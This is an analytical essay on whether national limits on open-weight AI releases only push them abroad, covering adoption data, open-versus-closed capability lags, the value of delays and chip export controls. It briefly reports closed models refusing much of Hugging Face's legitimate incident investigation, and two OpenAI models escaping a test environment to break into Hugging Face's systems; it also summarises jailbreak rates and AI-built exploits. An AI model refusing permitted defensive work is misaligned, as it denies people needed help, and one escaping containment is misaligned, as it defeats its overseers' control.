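# The objection that national limits on open-weight AI releases only move them abroad

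## What is the objection, and which proposal does it answer?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through a hosted service. These are called closed models, and they include the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers release open-weight models by posting the weights online for anyone to download. Well-known open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and from the American companies Meta, Google and Nvidia.

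Since 2023 some researchers have argued that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models, and that governments should be able to stop them. The usual objection is that a government can bind only the developers within its reach. If American law blocks the release of an American model and a Chinese company releases an equally capable one, people in the United States and elsewhere who want such a model will download the Chinese one. On this view, a release restriction (a rule that prevents publication or attaches conditions to it) invites jurisdictional arbitrage, in which people avoid a rule by getting what it restricts from a country without such a rule.

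Publication matters so much in this dispute because nobody can take it back. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out the case for restriction, puts the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 at about 129 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. It estimates that the model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train and about $4 an hour to run on rented chips. When Meta tried to limit an earlier model, LLaMA, to approved researchers, the weights leaked a week later.

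The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or patch a flaw. None of that works once someone has downloaded a model's weights. Anyone could remove the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of chosen examples) to remove its refusals or add skills the developer left out. The developer may publish a safer version later, but people who want the dangerous one will keep the old files.

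### The 2023 proposal

Seger and colleagues grant that open release has brought large net benefits for most software and most AI so far. They are concerned about "highly capable" models, which perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as or better than a person, and might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Where such risks outweigh the benefits, they write, developers should not open-source the model, "at least initially". It might become safe to publish later, as defences improve.

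The developer would assess a model's risks before any release, and more strictly if it planned to publish the weights. Testers would need to fine-tune the model themselves, because outsiders will do so as soon as they have it. If the model failed, the developer could still release it in stages and observe how people misuse it, let only vetted recipients download it, or give researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get through a hosted connection.

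Governments have a role because developers may not do any of this voluntarily. The paper lists liability for harms a developer could have foreseen, and regulation that requires assessments in advance, backed by licences or fines. It notes that only regulation can take effect before the weights are released, but does not settle the right mix of the two.

They also add a caveat that critics of restriction tend to overlook. In a footnote, they say they are not claiming that existing models are already too risky, and they make no prediction about the next generation. In the main text they go somewhat further, calling it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough for extreme harm. In other words, they favor preparing for the possibility and then testing for it. Under such a rule, most open-weight models would still be released as before.

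### Where the objection enters

The objection relies on an idea already in the paper, counterfactual possession. It is one of a set of factors that the paper takes from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's 2020 work on the publication of AI research, and uses to judge whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Counterfactual possession is how likely an attacker or defender would be to get the knowledge if nobody published it. The more likely that is, the less publication changes. Ordinary software bugs are the easy case because attackers find them anyway, so disclosing a bug gives attackers little and lets defenders repair it.

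Let H be the expected harm if people intent on misuse have some capability, and let q be the probability that they would get it from another source. A restriction that domestic developers fully obey then prevents (1 − q)H, which is the marginal risk of the release, or the risk it adds to what is already possible. Seger and colleagues discuss whether people would have a capability anyway without publication in general. The objector considers stopping publication in one country while it continues everywhere else, and claims that q is then close to 1.

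How close q is to 1 matters a great deal. At q = 0.9, the restriction still averts a tenth of the harm, and the paper considers harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths. The value of q is low when a closed model first reaches a capability and rises as others catch up, so the calculation also depends on how long they take.

The paper's recommendations address "governments" without saying what one of them should do if others decline to restrict releases. Elsewhere the paper suggests international institutions for safety research, with the physics laboratory CERN as one model, but countries can pool research without agreeing on release rules. The omission was easier to defend in 2023, when the authors expected advances at the frontier to come almost entirely from top laboratories in leading nations and placed most of the talent in the United States. But one of their own footnotes gives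 reason to doubt this concentration would last. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was in theory available for $450,000. If the cost of a capability falls tenfold in about two years, it will not stay with a few companies for long.

The writers quoted below were mostly arguing about the American policies of 2026, and none was replying to the 2023 paper. They share a claim about what happens when one country acts alone, which has a weaker and a stronger version.

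### Futility and backfire

The futility version denies that the restriction does any good:

1. A release restriction prevents harm only if it keeps a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.
2. Developers in other countries will publish weights with the same capability.
3. Once someone publishes weights anywhere, people everywhere can download them.
4. So the restriction prevents no harm, or next to none.

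The backfire version adds a cost:

5. Users who would have built on domestic open-weight models will build on foreign ones.
6. Influence over technical standards moves with those users, and so does whatever oversight the home country had.
7. So the restricting country ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, states the futility objection most plainly in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April paper. Gomes writes that restrictions in any single jurisdiction are unlikely to contain open-weight models because they are already available and easy to copy across borders. *Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street, makes the same point by asking whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily.

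Both versions of the objection appear in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay on the national security law site Just Security. The essay argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress and would redirect the global spread of open AI toward Chinese models. The first claim concerns rivalry between states, which is not what worried Seger and colleagues. A rule that did not slow Chinese progress could still keep a capability from criminals if Chinese developers held back their strongest weights.

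An opinion piece in The Hill argues only that limits would backfire, because an American retreat from open AI would entrench Qwen and DeepSeek and leave other countries reliant on Chinese laboratories. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise warns that rules penalising open models at home would cede leadership in them to other countries.

Either version can hold without the other. Suppose foreign open-weight models trail by a year in the capabilities that matter for weapons or hacking. The futility version then fails for that year, but a company that wants a cheap customer-service bot may still switch to Qwen, so the backfire premises still hold. Or suppose foreign models with those capabilities are available at once, but most businesses replace American open models with paid, closed American ones. Then the restriction is futile but causes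 little loss of influence. The futility version depends mostly on premise 2, which requires foreign developers to be willing as well as able. Premise 5 is about ordinary users, for whom there is more data.

### How good is the evidence?

The objectors' strongest evidence is on adoption. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main site for sharing models, reported in March that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. The gap has widened since.

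Researchers show the same preference. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models scientists use in papers on language models. Among papers that relied on a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use, and Qwen alone made up about half. Google's open-weight Gemma appeared in 1.9 percent of these papers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7 percent.

Counts of Qwen derivatives, models that other people have made by altering a published Qwen model, depend heavily on who is counting. Hugging Face found more than 113,000 in March, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, puts the total at 151,448, which is 2.6 times Meta's. Alibaba's own figure is above 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The 3 billion downloads in that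 headline are also Alibaba's figure and cover six months, while the accompanying figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta are Hugging Face's counts for 2026. The download figures are therefore only loosely comparable, but Qwen is clearly ahead.

This is decent evidence for premise 5. Chinese open-weight models are good enough and easy enough to get that a large part of the world already builds on them. But their rise took place while American developers were free to publish any model they liked, so we cannot use it to estimate how many more users a restriction would drive away.

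A rule aimed at the most dangerous models would also leave nearly all of these downloads unaffected. Hugging Face reports that half of the open models people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights or fewer, small enough for a phone. Automated systems further inflate the download counts of small models. Large models do have users, since the most popular models with 1 to 9 billion weights get only about four times the downloads of those above 100 billion. An objector could answer that developers choose a family of models, and that a family without a strong flagship also loses users of its smaller models. Rai describes a similar cycle, in which adoption leads to derivatives and derivatives attract new users. This is plausible, but download totals do not show whether it happens.

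The best evidence for futility comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser, and gave access only to a small group of organisations. Within weeks, R Street reports, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. If so, restricting access to Mythos did not restrict access to the capability. However, the later teams had an easier task, because they knew they were searching code in which Mythos had found serious flaws. The models they used were also already public, and several were American. The case therefore strengthens the futility argument for this one capability, but it doesn't show that foreign developers would replace a future model whose weights stayed private.

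Gomes goes further and argues that restriction pushes risk into places where nobody can see it. Without "governed alternatives", Gomes predicts, people turn to unsanctioned tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. The evidence is by analogy. American prosecutors broke up a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and in a survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show people getting around rules, but neither involves a limit on publishing weights. The argument also depends on a lack of governed alternatives, and the 2023 proposal offers some: staged release, gated downloads and research access. These would do less for a government in the global South that wants to run a model on its own machines,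 which is the case Gomes cares about most.

A second argument in the same paper is that closed models also have the weakness that restriction targets. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. But as Seger and colleagues point out, a company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the data its customers submit, and nobody can do that for a copy of a model on a private machine.

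Industry support for the objection is broad but rather thin. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter of 24 July whose signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Most of it concerns competition, cost and customers' control over their own systems. The objection appears in a single clause, which urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions that "drive innovation overseas", and the letter gives no evidence that restrictions would do so. It also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. As The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes, most of the large companies behind the letter have business interests in open models; Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them. Those interests are no reason to dismiss the claim,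 but they make the number of signatures weak evidence for it.

### Limits on releases, and bans on foreign models

Much of the American argument in 2026 was about a different policy, stopping Americans from using Chinese models. A second article at Just Security, which opposes such bans, lists proposals for an emergency declaration restricting commercial dealings in Chinese models, a ban on them in government systems, warning letters from regulators, and disclosure rules. The article appears to treat the July letter as a defence of Chinese models, although the letter never mentions China. Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban three days after the letter and favoured controls based on a model's capability and potential for misuse.

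A release restriction binds developers who would publish a model, while a ban on use binds companies and agencies that would adopt a foreign one. Law-abiding organizations will comply with a ban, but someone planning a cyberattack will not, so a ban doesn't answer the futility objection to release restrictions. It might reduce the backfire at home by keeping American firms from using Qwen, but it doesn't bind users in other countries, who are the main concern of the backfire argument.

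American officials once had nearly the opposite worry, that American releases of open weights would help China. In a July 2024 report on widely available weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, warned that rival countries could use published weights to get high-performing models without paying for the hardware to train them. If that was right, premise 2 is less secure than it looks, because some of the foreign supply would depend on American publication.

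The episode objectors cite most came two years later. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the directive the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

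On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that R Street places within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release the market's reply and say the timing was not a coincidence. R Street treats the model as an example of users turning elsewhere.

The directive cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because no laboratory trains, tests and packages a model of that size overnight. Z.ai must have nearly finished it before the Commerce Department acted. At most, the company changed the release date or rewrote the advertising, which did promise borderless access. The episode could show that users switched, since people who lost a hosted service on Friday could download a substitute on Saturday, but the numbers needed to show this are missing. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a figure of roughly 61 percent for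 Chinese open-weight models' share of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. But that share had been climbing from under 2 percent since late 2024, long before the directive.

One well-documented switch to GLM-5.2 had a different cause. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Because of these refusals, Hugging Face switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, even though Fable was back in service by then.

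The directive is also a poor stand-in for a release restriction because it took away a service that people were already using, which gives them a grievance and a reason to distrust the supplier. If a developer never publishes a model's weights, nobody loses something they already had.

The White House's review of new models leaves out open ones. An executive order in early June called for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release, and officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and expressly does not restrict open models after release. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported the next day in *Trump Admin Considering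 Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

By mid-October, the government still had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covers. Washington also had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, by then, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Under the terms reported in August, an American company that publishes a model's weights faces no review under the framework, while one that keeps an equally capable model closed is supposed to offer it to the government 30 days before release.

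## How soon would foreign models fill the gap, and is the delay worth having?

People who favour restriction can accept that foreign developers will eventually publish equally capable weights and still argue that a delay is useful. Until those weights appear, anyone who wants to misuse the capability has no copy of it, while defenders can use it through closed models and fix the weaknesses it would let others attack. In its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time". The value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do with it.

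### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. It gave two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

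The models also had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025.

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. A model with the necessary hacking skill may also get stuck because it loses track of a long task. Nobody was defending the simulated network. AISI did not tune the open models to get the most out of them, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

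A bigger uncertainty was how soon open models would match the newest closed ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, so its timing was weak evidence of how long the next catch-up would take.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, fell short of the strongest models at exploiting software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

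Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October estimate from the research group Epoch AI, Barry compares models on an index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165) from April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

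The lag of six to seven months in Barry's title is counted back from October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The same comparison gives a lag of roughly four to six months at release. An open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it, so only the lag at release shows how long people waited for the capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports both figures, using a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It still led the open models on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Other well-known models were between 71 days (Meta's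 Llama 3.1 405B in 2024) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo this December) behind at release. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the lag behind laboratories' internal models is probably longer.

Averages over many models fall between these figures. Epoch AI found a mean lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

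### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of the tests used. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. The likely reason is that developers can prepare for public questions, and such preparation may raise the scores of open models more than those of closed ones.

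CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern within one model. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Preparation may not explain all of the difference between the two tests, because a test has little room left to show a gap when every good model scores above 90. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares open and closed models in each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

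The lag also varies by skill, but estimates differ on whether it is longer or shorter in hacking. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal overall to a closed model from December 2025, but equal in hacking to one from February 2026, so its lag was shorter in hacking. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in hacking, at six to seven months compared with about four in general. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its studies, also reports a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

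Developers can choose which skills to improve. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Chip access and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) also affect how quickly a developer catches up. Because a single release can close months of the gap, any average depends on the period it covers.

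None of these studies gives a lag for help with biological weapons, the capability that most worried Seger and colleagues in 2023. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to anything else. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it measured how readily and fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

### From a lag to a delay

The delay that a restriction causes, D, is the time from when a domestic developer would have published a model's weights to when a foreign developer publishes an equal model. D is different from the lag, and it is zero if the foreign model comes first.

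Suppose an American company would have posted the weights of a record-setting model on the day it launched. Blocking publication then creates a delay equal to the whole lag. If the company had planned to wait a month before posting them, the delay is a month shorter. The measured lag is therefore an upper limit on D, provided that withholding the model does not change when foreign developers publish. Withholding it would slow developers who learn from American weights, but it might also prompt a company that sees an opening in the market to publish sooner.

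The delay D can fall well below the limit, even to zero, as Amazon's Ergo shows. Ergo became the strongest American open model when Amazon published it on 1 December, with a score of 323 on the index Raschka used. Four weeks earlier, Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. By that measure, a rule against releasing Ergo would have caused no delay. Where the best open models are already Chinese, an American restriction matters only if an American developer would have published something stronger.

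However, models should count as equal only if they are equally good at the dangerous skill, and a general index can be a misleading measure of that. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, so a model that is weaker overall could still be better at cyberattacks.

An example with invented numbers shows how D enters the decision. Suppose that publishing a certain model would cause 10 units of harm a month and bring 4 units of benefit. Restricting it carries a lasting cost of 12 units in lost influence. Then:

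net gain = (10 − 4) × D − 12

The restriction breaks even if the delay, D, is two months. It gains 6 units at three months and loses 6 at one. With these numbers, a delay of 64 days, equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, would bring only a slight gain, while six months would gain 24 units.

If defenders use the delay to finish work that prevents V units of harm after the foreign model arrives, the net gain rises by V. With a one-month delay, a V of 6 would be enough to break even. In a real case, the 12 would be the hardest number to estimate, and the adoption figures are not enough to determine it.

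The calculation also assumes that closed models don't give attackers the same help in the meantime. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in their simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's own models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they are comparing their employer's product with a competitor's. But the general point doesn't depend on their figures, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its refusals.

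### Do defenders use the time?

Hacking offers the best test so far of whether a delay is worth having. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That total overstates the protection, because finding a flaw protects no one until somebody repairs it and users install the repair.

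Mozilla did carry out repairs on a large scale, fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, against roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers credit both the new model and their own improved methods of directing models and filtering the results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

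*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw while users are still exposed. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

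Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days. The team had first spent over $100,000 on preparation and testing, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more. Similar attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed.

This weakens the delay reply, since few defenders had used their head start as energetically as Mozilla. But it doesn't show that the head start was wasted. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which suggests that Firefox's other protections made attacks harder. Nobody ran the same attack on a version of Firefox without the spring repairs, so we cannot say how much harm those repairs prevented.

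Fixing flaws faster also gives attackers more patches to study. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 complete takeovers from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The remedy is to get updates to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome now ship them weekly, but Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow. Faster updating has an advantage over any single patch because it also helps against the next model.

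A release restriction would not by itself give defenders the head start they had with Mythos. Anthropic gave them access to a model that attackers could not reach, though no law required it to. A rule against publishing weights stops people from copying them, but someone still has to give defenders access to the model during the delay.

Biological threats are harder to prepare for in a few months than cyberattacks. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. A company that already screens could probably improve its software in that time, but legislators would have to persuade or compel every other supplier to start, which would take much longer. A browser maker can send a security fix to all its users at once, and nobody has that kind of control over DNA suppliers. A short delay is therefore likely to achieve less in biology, even though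 the potential harm is greater.

### Open weights in the hands of defenders

Defenders use open models too, so withholding one also hinders them. In the best-known case, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 in July 2026 after closed models refused to do much of the investigation into the attack on the company. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt faster than defenders.

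The case exposes a weakness in the argument that the delay is worth having, which assumes that defenders can work with closed models. Defenders can't do so if the models' safeguards cannot distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Giving vetted organisations access with fewer refusals would help, but only those that had arranged it before an attack began.

The Hugging Face case is weaker as an argument against restricting the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was already public and, by both AISI's and CAISI's measurements, months behind the best closed models, so a limit on stronger releases would have left it available. Showing that such a limit would have hurt Hugging Face would require evidence that only a model covered by the limit could have done the job.

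The Firefox experiment is a better example here because it used the open model that was best at hacking. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw their attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. In the worked example, discoveries like this count toward the 4 units of monthly benefit.

### Marginal risk and repeated delays

The value of a delay depends on the marginal risk of the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for assessing that risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first names a specific threat, then estimates the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework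 to earlier studies of misuse and found that the research was not sufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

Marginal risk falls as other public models catch up. They had not caught up with Mythos in June, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that they had. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. Uren's position was much easier to defend after GLM-5.3 came out.

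Comparing each release only with the previous best open model can also hide a large change. On the same test, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent and Kimi K3 at 32 percent. A regulator who made only that comparison might reasonably have called Kimi K3's added risk small. But several such steps could greatly increase what attackers can do, even if no single release looked decisive.

Several short delays may be worth more together than each one alone. Suppose four models in a year are each delayed by one month, with the same harms and benefits as in the worked example. If each restriction loses another 12 units of influence, the total is a net loss of 24. If the 12 units are lost only once, because users who have left for Chinese models cannot leave again, the total is a net gain of 12. The actual total could be anywhere between the two, since repeated restrictions might drive away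 users who would have tolerated one.

The benefits of repeated delays add up for some threats but may not for others. Each month that criminals lack a better hacking tool, they carry out fewer or less successful attacks, so four such months prevent roughly four times as much harm as one. But someone who needs a capability only once, for instance to design a pathogen, can wait, and delay only postpones the harm unless defences improve in the meantime. Repeated delays therefore help against that threat if each one brings a lasting improvement, such as wider DNA screening. Patching the flaws that today's models can find helps less, since a stronger model may find others.

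## Can control of chips, model access and hosting slow foreign releases?

A government that cannot forbid a foreign release may still control what the developer needs to build the model or what others need to run it. This reply challenges premise 2 of the objection, that developers abroad will publish weights with the same capability, on the grounds that such controls could delay their releases. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". The possible chokepoints are the chips that train models, access to stronger models for distillation, and the clouds and websites that run and store the weights.

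### How much time do chip controls buy?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) formally describes the pattern behind the argument for controlling chips. The cost of training a model to a given capability falls over time, as it did for GPT-3, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. More developers can then afford that capability, but the biggest spenders can also build something better with the same money. They therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, which then spread to developers with less compute.

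Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a figure for how fast it spreads. They placed 179 models on one scale of ability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and estimated how much less training compute a given level of ability needed each year. Their central estimate is a sixfold fall. A rival with a fraction f of the leader's compute can match the leader's model once better methods have cut the compute it needs by a factor of 1/f:

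lag in years = ln(1/f) / ln 6

Each halving of the rival's compute delays its arrival by roughly 4.6 months, regardless of how much it started with. The rival therefore arrives about seven months later with a third of the compute and about fifteen months later with a tenth.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, to measure how ability rises with compute. Their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold.

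| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag with one third of the compute | Lag with one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months |
| 50-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

The formula also assumes that the rival's compute stays fixed. If it doubles every year, the seven months become about five and the fifteen become eleven. The formula assumes, too, that both sides have equally good data and engineers and put the same share of their chips into the model. Finally, it assumes that the rival trains its model without help from anyone else's and publishes it as soon as it finishes.

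The most doubtful assumption is that both sides get each new method at the same time. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023, so improvements spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers. Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In that model, a laboratory with as many staff as the leader but a tenth of the research compute progresses at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. If it had to discover everything for itself, it would fall further behind every year instead of trailing by a steady fifteen months.

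Chip controls do little to slow the development of small, specialised models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3. They warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A country could cut a rival's supply of advanced chips by 90% and hardly delay a model of that size.

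### The record under chip controls

Chinese developers released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro while American chip controls were in force. The models' measured lags were mostly between two and seven months. By the formula, a developer four months behind has about 55 percent of the leader's compute, and one seven months behind has about 35 percent. If the Chinese companies have much less compute than that, something other than their own chips is reducing their lag.

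Some critics conclude that the controls have failed. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on governments to abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. Just Security argues that such controls may gain time but no longer decide who leads in AI. Who leads matters little here, because a release restriction needs the controls only to gain time.

The controls also had large gaps. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips, gets round the controls by renting computing from foreign clouds, and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment. The committee nonetheless blames weak Chinese chipmaking for "lagging model capabilities". Its findings would fit equally well if the controls had done little or if they had held Chinese developers back by some months, and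 nobody knows what Moonshot or Z.ai would have released with unlimited chips.

The United States has since tried to close the cloud route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, although American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

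This makes 2027 a better test than earlier years. If the rule works, Chinese models should fall further behind, though not immediately, because companies may already have trained their next models on rented chips. The bureau will decide license applications case by case, so generous licensing could restore much of the access that the rule cuts off.

Chip controls may have only a modest effect on foreign releases. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. About 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a reasonable rate for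 Nvidia's H100 generation. A large foreign company that can buy some chips lawfully and rent others might well get that many.

But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a laboratory uses chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. A chip shortage may therefore hurt a rival more by limiting how many ideas it can try than by blocking one big model. This harm takes longer to show, and the rival can more easily make up for it by copying other laboratories' ideas.

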